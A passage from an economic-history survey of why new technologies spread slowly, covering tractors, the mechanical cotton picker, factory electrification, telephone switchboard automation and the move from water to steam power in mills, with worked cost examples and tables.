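This evidence complicates Manuelli and Seshadri's account, which represents tractor quality with a single number. Averaging over farms hides the fact that a Fordson was close to useless for weeding corn at any price, however well it ploughed wheat fields. Gross's results still support Manuelli and Seshadri's view that many farmers without tractors were making a sensible choice.

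Manuelli and Seshadri deliberately did not model why tractors improved so slowly. In 1921, International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding the project that became the Farmall, and it survived only because the company's president provided special money. Gross argues that manufacturers had too little incentive to make tractors more versatile, because much of the benefit would go to the companies that made compatible implements. The better tractor may have arrived late for reasons like these, and farmers may have adopted it without delay once it did.

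### Waiting for a better machine

When machines are improving, a farmer may be better off waiting to buy one, even if today's model would already pay for itself. Owning a machine for a year costs more when a better or cheaper one is coming, because the old one loses more of its value.

Suppose a tractor costs $1,000 and loses a tenth of its value to wear each year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A farmer who buys it and sells it a year later gets $900, which is worth $857 today. Leaving out fuel and repairs, the year's use has cost $143. If new tractors of the same quality also become 10 percent cheaper during the year, the used one sells for $810, worth $771 today, and the year's use costs $229. A farmer who would save $160 a year by using the tractor should buy in the first case and wait in the second. Manuelli and Seshadri include this effect in the rent that farmers in their model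 pay.

To compare buying now with buying in two years, suppose instead that the farmer will retire in ten years, and that a $1,000 tractor works equally well until then and is worthless afterwards. Today's model saves $160 at the end of each year. The model on sale in two years will cost the same and save $220 a year.

| Choice | Savings in today's money | Cost in today's money | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
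| Buy now | $1,235 | $1,000 | $235 |
| Wait two years for the better model | $1,290 | $907 | $383 |
| Wait two years, but the model is no better | $938 | $907 | $31 |

Buying now is profitable, but waiting for the better model is more profitable. Waiting is the better choice only if the later model is a good deal better, saving more than about $195 a year.

The farmer could also buy now and trade the tractor in after two years, but the better model would lower its resale value, and another farmer in the same position would then pay at most $612 for it. Two years' use would cost $445 in today's money and save only $298. A farmer with more work for the tractor, who could save at least $240 a year with today's model, would gain by buying now and trading it in later. Larger farms may therefore buy first even when everyone expects a better machine.

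In January 1922, Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395, so a farmer who had bought one a month earlier could have saved $230 by waiting. Price records don't show how many farmers expected such savings. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that, outside the war years, the price of a tractor of a given quality changed little after the mid-1930s, so farmers then had less reason to wait. Their wage bills were also about to double.

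## Rebuilding farms and factories around a machine

Some machines pay off fully only after their owners have changed many other things. The American mechanical cotton picker and the electric factory motor are two well-studied cases. Both worked for years before most users got the full benefit, because their fields, buildings or labour contracts still suited the old method. Growers and manufacturers needed to make complementary investments, each worth more once the others were in place.

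### The mechanical cotton picker

In 1946, machines harvested about 90 percent of American small-grain acreage and almost none of the cotton. International Harvester began commercial production of a cotton picker in 1948. Its moist, barbed spindles turned inside the plant and pulled the cotton from the bolls.

*Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) estimates the cost of harvesting a pound of cotton by machine and by hand. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) dates the spread of the mechanical picker. The table combines the two, with costs in cents at 1960 prices.

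| Region | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1959 | Machines pick 10% of crop | 10–90 lag (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | 6.9 and 13.1 | 5.0 and 12.1 | 1951 | 11 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 and 11.8 | 7.5 and 9.8 | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 11.1 and 10.7 | 9.2 and 9.7 | 1960 | 9 |

Harvest costs explain why the West adopted machine picking first and the Southeast last, but not why it spread slowly in the Delta states. Machine picking was cheaper there from the start, yet it did not reach 90 percent of the crop until about 1967. Even the largest Delta plantations adopted it at very different times. The Hopson plantation in Mississippi picked its whole crop with experimental machines from 1944, while Lee Wilson and Company, with 50,000 acres in Arkansas, started only in the late 1950s.

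Grove and Heinicke think the main reason was that picking was not the only job that took a lot of labour. In the humid South, workers also had to thin and weed the crop with hoes in early summer, and growers had no good substitute for this work until the late 1950s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plantation needs 4 families for ploughing and planting, 8 for weeding and 10 for picking. It has to keep families all year, so it keeps 10. A mechanical picker alone would reduce that to 8. Weedkiller alone would save nothing, since the harvest would still take 10. With both, the plantation needs only 4. The mechanical picker therefore saves two families' labour on a plantation without weedkiller and six on one that already uses it.

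Western growers hired most of their hand pickers for the season. Their fields were large and flat, and had fewer weeds because they were dry. In the hills of North Carolina, one grower returned a mechanical picker to the dealer because of the steep slopes and narrow terraces.

Machine-picked cotton contained more moisture and debris than hand-picked cotton, so engineers had to redesign the gins that separate fibre from seed. Growers also needed chemicals to strip the leaves before the harvest. In 1946 Congress funded a research programme to adapt the plant and every stage of cotton growing to the machine.

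Higher yields also helped. Driving a picker over an acre costs about the same whether the crop is thin or thick, so a heavier crop lowers the cost per pound. Average yields rose from 273 pounds an acre in the late 1940s to 475 in the early 1960s, largely because growers used more fertiliser and better seed. By the time machine picking became profitable in the Southeast, growers further west had worked out the methods and the new gins were available. This probably explains why the Southeast, the last region to start, had the shortest 10–90 lag. International Harvester estimated in 1947 that the entire potential market was 7,113 machines, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000.

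### Tenants on yearly contracts

The yearly tenant contracts that had made tractors less useful on southern plantations may also have held back the picker. *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South* (Whatley, 1985) argued that these contracts discouraged inventors and landlords who might have mechanised part of the work. *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (Whatley, 1987) added that the contracts delayed the picker's invention.

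Low wages were another obstacle. Whatley considered a hypothetical $1,500 picking machine that would last ten years and cost $5 a bale to run, with interest at 6 percent. It would have broken even at about 18 bales a year at the picking wages of the late 1920s, but at about 89 at the average wages of the 1930s.

Tenancy contracts began to break down before any mechanical cotton picker was on sale. During the Depression, the federal government paid landlords to grow less cotton but did not guarantee tenants a share of the money. *Labor for the Picking* (Whatley, 1983) presents evidence that this policy and the Depression itself led landlords to replace tenants and mules with hired workers and tractors. With so many people out of work, landlords could find workers to pick the cotton at harvest time without keeping them all year.

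Heinicke and Grove doubt that southern customs and contracts did much to slow adoption of the picker once it was on the market. The Delta states and the Southeast had similar institutions, yet the Delta reached 10 percent adoption only two years after the West and seven years before the Southeast. The contrast disappears at 20 percent, which the Delta reached four years after the West and four years before the Southeast, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, the Southeast changed rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with strong resistance there. Heinicke and Grove accept that the same institutions may have delayed the picker's invention, so Whatley's argument is more convincing for the years before 1948.

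### Did the picker drive workers away?

Millions of people, many of them African Americans, left the cotton fields after the Second World War. Peterson and Kislev (1986) attributed 79 percent of the fall in hand picking to rising wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine picking. In *The Second Great Emancipation*, Holley (2000) also argued that workers left mainly for better opportunities, and that the mechanical picker allowed cotton growing to continue without them.

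Grove and Heinicke point out that pay for picking fell by 31 percent after inflation between 1949 and 1964. If workers had been leaving faster than growers' need for them declined, pay should have risen. In their main model, which covers 12 states, cheaper machines account for 47 percent of the fall in hand picking and wages outside farming account for 4 percent.

Those shares depend on how the model treats crop yields. When Grove and Heinicke assume, as Peterson and Kislev did, that yields affect the supply of pickers but not growers' demand for them, the shares become 10 and 26 percent. A simpler estimate that avoids this choice again gives machines the larger role. The fall in pay also supports that conclusion, although growers also needed fewer pickers for other reasons. Between 1956 and 1958, for example, the government paid growers to take land out of cotton.

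All these estimates concern cotton picked by hand, and migration had a partly separate history. War industries and the armed forces drew workers away in the 1940s, and the economic historian Gavin Wright thinks the resulting shortage helped bring about the mechanical picker. In 1950, between 75 and 100 South Carolina growers bought the machines in case they ran short of workers, then kept harvesting by hand. In an earlier study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker. In the South, the machine displaced workers mostly after 1959. Migration therefore seems to have encouraged mechanisation at first, and mechanisation later eliminated the jobs of many who had stayed.

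### Four ways to drive a factory

In the early 1880s, most American factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that was a poor order for the work. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop an entire factory. Where belts ran between floors, fire could spread through the holes.

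Manufacturers at first replaced only the engine. In the mid-1890s, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, used one electric motor to turn the shafts for 1,200 looms and another to turn the shafts for 500. The electricity came from a dam upriver, so the mill no longer had to produce its power on site. The layout and the belts stayed as they were. A shoe factory in Maine still used this arrangement in 1962.

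Factories next divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. Shafts could now run in almost any direction, and in 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building. A manager could run one department overtime without turning the shafts in the others. This arrangement, called "group drive", typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was usually only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving was at most about 1 percent of that cost.

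In the last stage, which engineers called "unit drive", each machine had its own motor and the overhead shafts disappeared. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the rest. Cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and have skylights. Operators could control a machine's speed more precisely, and a motor failure stopped only one machine.

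Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. It therefore usually cost more to install, although it saved on energy and maintenance. Its main attraction was higher output. In 1901 the electrical engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The reports came from manufacturers who had already made the change and chose to discuss it at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate what an average factory would have gained.

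Most factories could not follow yet. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive, and building the motor into the machine was still just a "trend" in 1928. Many small firms could not afford a power plant, and cheap electricity from utilities came late. Factories generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Many owners also kept group drive because their old plants still worked and they could not recover the money they had spent on them.

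Utilities offered advice as well as power. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and provided free engineering and installation, because a factory that simply attached motors to its machines might gain little.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Devine reports electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove factory machinery, output per hour of labour, and output per unit of capital. The two output measures are rescaled here so that 1899 equals 100.

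| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

A logistic curve drawn through the first and last electric shares takes about 31 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The electric share rose by about as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s, but output per hour grew by 12 percent in the 1910s and 72 percent in the 1920s.

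In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) attribute the difference to how manufacturers used the motors. Before the 1920s, many firms added motors to old plants and used each one to drive a group of machines. In the 1920s, high investment let them build new plants, often on a single storey, in which each machine had its own motor. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, compared with 0.2 percent in the previous decade. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. Output per unit of capital also tended to rise more in industries that electrified more.

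Nobody counted how many factories used group drive and how many used unit drive, which is the weak point in this explanation. Devine inferred the date of the change from engineering debates, machine designs and the growth of utilities. The national figures don't distinguish a motor turning an old shaft from one built into a new machine, so they can't show directly whether the factories that rearranged their work produced the surge.

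Other changes happened while factories were electrifying. David and Wright give equal weight to the end of mass immigration, after which real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* also discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's emphasis on large firms run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s, Ford cut the time from mining ore to finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by taking control of its own mines and freight. Electric motors helped with such changes, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from them.

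### Britain and Japan

British manufacturing had a similar but smaller surge. Total factor productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War, and capital per unit of output fell in every branch. Real labour costs had risen about as fast in Britain as in the United States between 1913 and 1924. Electric motors and expensive labour were therefore not enough for growth on the American scale. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of coping with high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily.

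Britain also electrified faster once it had begun in earnest. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan's factories had switched more completely than America's by 1930. Many small Japanese weaving sheds went straight from hand looms to electric ones, so they had no steam plant to replace. Both countries could copy methods that American engineers had spent decades working out, which suggests that much of the American delay came from going first.

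The Japanese productivity figures are less clear. In one set of estimates, manufacturing productivity grew by 4.3 percent a year in the 1920s and 2.2 percent a year in the periods before and after. In an older set, it grew more slowly in the 1920s than in the surrounding years. David and Wright prefer the first set because it adjusts for working hours and for how heavily firms used their equipment.

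### General-purpose technology as an explanation

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, such a technology creates opportunities for its users to invent things of their own. Those inventions make the original technology more valuable, which encourages more firms to adopt it. This dependence on users' inventions can also slow early adoption. A lathe maker has little reason to redesign its lathes for electric motors while few customers have electricity, and a factory gains less from electricity while it still has the old lathes.

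The label doesn't help much in predicting how long a delay will last. Other economists have applied it to water wheels, railways, lasers, the internet and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that the concept is "getting out of hand". In theoretical models, a technology can start slowly for several reasons, including that resources are diverted into research, old skills become obsolete and firms are unsure whether to adopt it. Electrification took very different lengths of time in the United States, Britain and Japan. A forecast has to identify the specific things users lack and estimate how long they will take to get them.

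*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) applies the lesson of electrification to computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Some economists thought the statistics were at fault, and others thought the benefits of computers had been exaggerated. David argued that firms were still making the necessary changes in skills, equipment and organisation, which usually take decades. He thought firms might not succeed, because they can spend heavily on changes that turn out not to help.

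### The productivity J-curve

Even successful reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute this to how statisticians measure investment. They count new buildings and motors, but leave out much of the time staff spend planning a new layout, retraining and testing new routines, even though that work also creates lasting value.

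Suppose a firm's only measured input is labour. It spends $10 million a year on labour and makes goods worth $10 million. In the second period, a tenth of its staff stop making goods to reorganise the factory. In the third, everyone returns to production and the firm makes more than before. The new organisation is now an input too, and its yearly wear plus a normal return on its cost comes to $0.3 million.

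| $ million | Before | During reorganisation | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goods produced | 10.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Reorganisation, valued at cost | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Labour | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Use of the new organisation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Productivity with reorganisation counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 22 percent, roughly tracing a J. The statistics understate the firm's productivity in the second period because they omit $1 million of output. In the third, they overstate the improvement because they omit the cost of using the new organisation.

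A fall in measured productivity does not show that a rise is coming, because the figures for the second period would have been the same if the new layout had been useless.

Total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing slowed from about 0.7 percent a year in 1889–1909 to 0.2 percent in 1909–19, then surged in the 1920s, a pattern that resembles a J-curve. Uncounted reorganisation could explain the whole slowdown only if its share of manufacturing output was about 5 percentage points higher in 1919 than in 1909. But David and Wright think the First World War may have delayed the move to unit drive. If so, part of the slowdown came from factories putting off their reorganisation, and the surge of the 1920s was partly catching up.

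## Automating the telephone switchboard

The long delay in electrifying factories is easy to understand, because electrification eventually changed most of the work inside them. Connecting a telephone call is a much narrower job, but automating it also took decades. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine for it in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and kept redirecting his calls. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't install its first automatic exchange until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and closed its last manual one in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

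*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why automating the telephone switchboard took nearly 90 years. By the 1920s, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. It could raise capital, its engineers had studied automatic switching for years, and its subsidiary Western Electric made its equipment. Lack of credit, poor information and disputes with suppliers therefore can't explain much of the delay.

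The dates of the first and last exchange make diffusion look slower than it was for most customers. In the Bell system (AT&T and its regional subsidiaries), 32 percent of telephones had automatic service by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. A logistic curve through those two points takes about 38 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and the Depression accounts for some of that. Feigenbaum and Gross also report that 56 percent of Bell exchanges were automatic at the end of 1939, though this figure seems to come from the same count of telephones. AT&T finished converting its exchanges on Santa Catalina, which had only about 2,000 residents. At least one other company took longer, since Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, dates the country's last manual switchboard to 1991.

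### What depended on the operator

In a manual exchange, a light on the switchboard showed an operator that someone wanted to make a call. She asked for the number and, in a large city, usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other telephone and plugged in the wire that completed the connection. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. At busy times she might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour.

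This system became harder to run as cities grew. Q subscribers form Q(Q − 1)/2 different pairs, so an area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. Operators had to learn more exchange names and pass calls through more switchboards. By 1930 the industry employed nearly 190,000 operators, and an AT&T memo warned that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

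For a long time, automatic switches were no better than manual ones. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found no "material savings" over manual service, which was already fast and accurate. Its engineers kept testing, and visited smaller companies that had installed Strowger's system. They did not recommend automatic switching until 1917, and then only for local calls in cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to reduce the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent. Part of the first thirty years' delay was therefore spent waiting for a better machine, as with the tractor.

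The other obstacle was that AT&T had built the rest of its business around operators.

| Part of the business | With operators | What automatic service required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbering | Callers gave an exchange name and a four-digit number | A way to dial the name |
| Handsets and directories | Handsets had no dial | New handsets and directories for all subscribers |
| Billing | Operators timed calls and wrote tickets | New ways to monitor calls and prepare bills |
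| Buildings | Exchanges housed manual switchboards | Rewiring, and sometimes a new building |
| Customers' habits | Callers asked for a number | Lessons in dialling |
| Help and emergencies | The operator who answered could assist | Separate information and emergency services |
| Staffing | Operators were over half the workforce | Fewer operators and more maintenance staff |
| Prices | Wages made up most of the costs that varied with use | New accounts, and regulators' approval for new rates |

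Numbering was a less obvious problem. A dial has ten positions, so callers could not use it to enter the name of an exchange. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so callers could dial the first three letters of the name and then the number. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this change.

They reject a simpler explanation, that the operator's job combined several tasks and the machine could do only one, because AT&T had little trouble giving the other tasks to different workers once the machines arrived. The harder problem was that switching was connected to everything else the company did.

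### A repeatable changeover

AT&T gradually turned all this into a standard procedure. According to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), an exchange typically needed two to three years of preparation. The local company obtained regulatory approval, installed the equipment, handed out dial telephones and new directories, and taught customers to dial through demonstrations, newspapers, radio and films. It also hired temporary operators for jobs that would soon be eliminated. Then, usually at midnight on a Saturday, technicians took a few minutes to cut the wires to the old switchboard and connect them to the machines.

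Later exchanges benefited from the experience of earlier ones, but local managers chose their own dates. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

Two or three years of preparation can't by itself explain why automation took sixty years to spread, because AT&T's subsidiaries could prepare many exchanges at once. The need to redesign the business helps explain why AT&T started late, but is less helpful in explaining why the company took so long to finish.

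### Why automating one task can raise costs

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how links between tasks can block automation. A firm's product requires n activities. Each activity involves its own task and one task shared by all the activities. For AT&T the shared task was connecting calls, and in a factory it might be supplying power. The firm can do each task by hand or by machine.

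Within an activity, automating either of the two tasks lowers the cost by α/2. Using the same method for both lowers it by a further β, because they work better together. The cost of one activity is therefore

g = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks automated) − (β if the methods match)

The n activities together cost ng. The model multiplies this by n again, on the assumption that a firm with more activities is more complicated to run, so each unit of output costs n²g. Automating each task has a fixed cost of θ. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the options are as follows.

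| What the firm automates | Cost per unit of output | Fixed cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1 − β)n² = 0.80n² | 0 |
| Only the shared task | (1 − α/2)n² = 0.85n² | θ |
| Only the n separate tasks | (1 − α/2)n² = 0.85n² | nθ |
| Everything | (1 − α − β)n² = 0.50n² | (n + 1)θ |

Automating only the shared task saves 0.15 in each activity but loses the 0.20 saved by matching methods. The firm would be worse off even if the machine were free, and this is true whenever β is greater than α/2. If β were 0.1, the same machine would lower the unit cost from 0.90n² to 0.85n², and a large enough firm could profitably start with it.

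Full automation lowers the unit cost by 0.30n², which is αn². The matching benefit cancels out because the firm has it both before and after. Close links between tasks therefore don't reduce the saving per unit from full automation. But they do mean that a small first step is no longer profitable, so the firm has to pay for the whole change before it gains anything.

The firm also needs enough output to cover the fixed cost of automating. In the model, full automation raises profit by αn², the fall in unit cost, times the average of output before and after, minus (n + 1)θ, where θ is the cost of automating one task. Suppose the firm has five activities (n = 5), each task costs $100,000 to automate, and full automation cuts the unit cost from $20 to $12.50. Automating all six (n + 1) tasks costs $600,000, so the firm does better to keep its operators unless its output before and after automation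 averages more than 80,000 units.

The model is only an illustration, since Feigenbaum and Gross did not measure α or β for AT&T. The company ran manual and automatic exchanges side by side for decades, and had to develop special switchboards to connect them. In the model's terms, such equipment reduces the loss from mixing methods, so it allows the gradual automation that the model otherwise rules out.

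### What happened when cities changed over

AT&T kept no complete list of changeovers, so Feigenbaum and Gross built one. They and their assistants reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages and added an AT&T list of large cities. They found 688 cities where automatic service had begun by April 1940, and combined the changeover dates with full census records from 1910 to 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross's main comparison covers 2,846 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched to automatic service at once. By the 1940 census, 261 of them had automatic service. Feigenbaum and Gross compared changes in the telephone workforce of these 261 cities with changes over the same years in cities that still had manual service, allowing for trends that differed by state and city size.

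The estimated change in the number of operators is −0.443 on a logarithmic scale, a fall of about 36 percent, though the paper describes it as nearly 50 percent. Operators over 25 lost fewer jobs than younger ones, probably because the remaining work, such as long-distance calls, needed more experience. After a changeover, telephone companies employed about 14 percent more electrical engineers, 11 percent more female clerks, 9 percent more managers and 7 percent more mechanics, but about 10 percent fewer electricians.

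These changes show that the companies reorganised when they automated. They are weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay, because almost any large machine creates work for mechanics and engineers. The argument that it caused the delay depends mostly on AT&T's internal records.

Jobs also grew outside the telephone industry. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the share of working young women (white and American-born, like nearly all operators) who were telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points, and the share who were waitresses rose by 0.8 points. Young women's overall employment rate did not fall. Women who were already operators did worse. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely than similar women to be working a decade later.

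### Why small exchanges waited longest

By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had automatic service in at least part of the city. The figure was 79 percent for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not switch sooner, so a general shortage of workers does not seem to explain why some cities switched before others.

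Feigenbaum and Gross attribute it to the way the cost of manual service grew with the number of possible connections. Suppose an automatic exchange saves s for each possible connection, of which there are roughly Q²/2, and has a fixed cost F. It pays when sQ²/2 > F, so the threshold size is

Q* = √(2F/s)

Automating an exchange with 10,000 subscribers would save 100 times as much as automating one with 1,000. The saving per connection therefore has to quadruple to halve the size at which automating an exchange becomes profitable, whereas the reaper's saving per acre only has to double to halve the threshold for farms. At a steady growth rate, quadrupling takes twice as long as doubling. Feigenbaum and Gross also expect improvements to slow down over time, which would further delay automation at the smallest exchanges. Many exchanges were small, since 43.5 percent of Americans still lived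 in rural areas in 1940.

Costs probably grew more slowly than the square of the network, because an operator's workload depends on the calls people make, and most possible connections are never used. Across the American telephone industry, the number of employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, while the number of telephones grew nearly fivefold. Costs may still have risen in the largest cities, but the national average gives no sign that they grew with the square of the network everywhere. Equipment for a village exchange presumably also cost less than equipment for a city. Even with a weaker relationship, large exchanges would still automate first, which matches the city data.

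The early history of Strowger's system fits this account less easily. Its first buyers were a few independent companies, which used it especially in small rural exchanges because it worked at night, when they could not easily provide service. AT&T's small exchanges could have benefited in the same way, so they may have waited so long partly because the company chose to concentrate on its problems in large cities.

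### Was AT&T a special case?

AT&T had little competition in most places, and regulators limited the return it could earn on its capital. Either could have weakened its incentive to cut costs. If so, we could learn little about ordinary firms from how slowly AT&T automated.

Feigenbaum and Gross reply that this kind of regulation encouraged companies to buy equipment, because they could use the expense to justify higher prices. Newspapers reported several price increases that came with dial service. A monopoly can also spread a fixed cost over more customers. A study they cite found that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. Other countries were just as slow to automate their telephone exchanges. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

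The foreign comparison shows that American regulation was not the main cause of the delay. It can't show what competition would have done, because the British and Australian services were state-run. America's independent telephone companies are better evidence of that. Thousands of them entered the market after Bell's original patents expired in 1894, and many competed directly with AT&T, yet only a handful adopted automatic switching before AT&T did. Many were small, so this evidence is imperfect too, but it makes monopoly a less likely explanation for the first thirty years. We don't know how much faster competing companies would have finished automating.

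### Isolated and interdependent tasks

Economic models of automation usually treat a firm's work as a list of separate tasks and assume that a machine can take over any one of them without affecting the rest. This assumption is reasonable for isolated tasks. A washing machine replaces washing by hand, and a robot that checks a shop's shelves for missing goods requires few other changes. In such cases β is close to zero, and the firm only needs to ask whether the machine's savings cover its cost.

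Connecting calls was an interdependent task, meaning that how it was done affected how people did other tasks. More recently, barcode scanners required suppliers to print codes on packages, and shops needed inventory software to get the full benefit. When the US tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it also had to introduce a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices.

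Technologies differ in how much change they require. Feigenbaum and Gross give hybrid corn as an example of a technology that needed no dramatic changes in farming, though it could require other investments before it paid off fully. The amount of change can also depend on how a technology is used. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who contrast two uses of AI. Software that detects fraudulent payments fits into a bank's existing procedures, but a retailer that used AI to ship goods before customers ordered them would need a new way of doing business.

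Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for interdependent tasks where bottlenecks have formed, as they did at the switchboard. It also matters whether AI can take over a whole chain of tasks at once. If a robot waiter only carries plates, the restaurant still needs someone else to take orders, clear tables and bring the bill. A robot that did all of these jobs would disrupt the restaurant less.

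## Sunk investment in the move from water to steam

A nineteenth-century miller who replaced a water wheel with a steam engine had far less to reorganise than AT&T. Both devices turned a shaft, so the miller could keep the same saws or millstones, raw materials and customers. Yet American flour and lumber mills took decades to move to steam, and in 1880 more than half still used water.

*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the delay to switching costs, meaning what a user of the old technology loses or pays by changing. The largest was the money owners had put into wheels, dams and millponds, which they could not easily resell. Sunk investment does not easily explain why many new mills also bought water wheels, since they had no old wheel to abandon. New mills could have spread steam quickly, because mills opened and closed constantly, and only 2 percent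 of those active in 1880 had existed in 1850.

### New mills and old ones

Hornbeck and colleagues transcribed the surviving records of the Census of Manufactures for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. Their sample covers 689 counties and has about 80,000 records, each describing one mill in one census year. They matched mills from one census to the next by owner, business and location.

| Type of mill | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 |
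| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New since the last census, using steam | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| New since the last census, using water | 56% | 58% | 41% |
| Older, already using steam | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Older, switched from water to steam | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Older, still using water | 18% | 11% | 14% |

In 1860, 29 percent of new mills used steam, compared with 8 percent of surviving mills that had used water at the previous census. By 1880, the shares had risen to 47 percent and about 12 percent. New mills were about four times as likely to use steam, even though the survivors tended to be larger and large mills had more to gain from steam.

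To check whether new mills had simply opened in places that suited steam, Hornbeck and colleagues estimated how much waterpower each county's rivers could supply. A stream's theoretical horsepower is 0.1134 times its flow in cubic feet per second times its fall in feet. A stream carrying 20 cubic feet per second over a 10-foot drop could supply about 23 horsepower, roughly what a typical mill used. Their comparison controlled for each county's total water flow, ruggedness, coal and access to markets, to separate the effect of waterpower from that of other local advantages.

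In 1850, counties with one standard deviation less waterpower had 65 percent fewer water mills, and the share of their mills using steam was 9 percentage points higher. Over the next decade, that share grew by a further 7 points relative to other counties, and the number of mills grew about 22 percent more. These differences alone do not show that existing water wheels slowed the switch to steam, because scarce waterpower makes steam more attractive to new and existing mills alike. The difference between how the two groups responded is better evidence. In counties with less waterpower, new mills were 17 to 19 points more likely to use steam, while existing water mills were only 3 to 5 points more likely to switch.

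### How new mills got stuck with water

Steam was better for large mills and worse for small ones. Census records do not give the cost of power at each mill, so Hornbeck and colleagues built a model of mills opening, growing, switching and closing. They chose the model's costs so that its results matched 15 facts about real mills, including their sizes, closure rates and use of steam. Steam mills were larger than water mills but closed more often, which suggests that they produced each unit more cheaply but had higher fixed costs.

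| Estimated cost, in 1850 dollars | Water | Steam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase in 1850 | $433 | $583 |
| Purchase once steam's price had settled | $433 | $219 |
| Fixed operating cost per year | $269 | $757 |
| Marginal cost of production | — | 9% lower than water |

Steam had the lower marginal cost, even though mills had to pay for coal and not for river water. Much of the expense of steam was fixed, because even a small mill needed an engineer and kept its engine running all day. A water mill that outgrew its stream could get more power only through increasingly expensive alterations.

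These estimates show roughly how large a mill must be to gain from steam. In the model, steam's lower marginal cost lets a mill cut its price and raise its sales by about 56 percent. A sixth of sales is left after paying for labour and materials, so steam adds about 9.3 cents of profit for every dollar the mill would have sold using water. This added profit has to cover an extra $488 a year in operating costs. Suppose the owner must also earn back a fifth of any purchase cost each year, to allow for interest and the high chance that the mill will close.

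| | Sales at which a new mill chooses steam | Sales at which a water mill switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 1850 | $5,500 | $6,500 |
| Once steam's price had settled | $4,800 | $5,800 |

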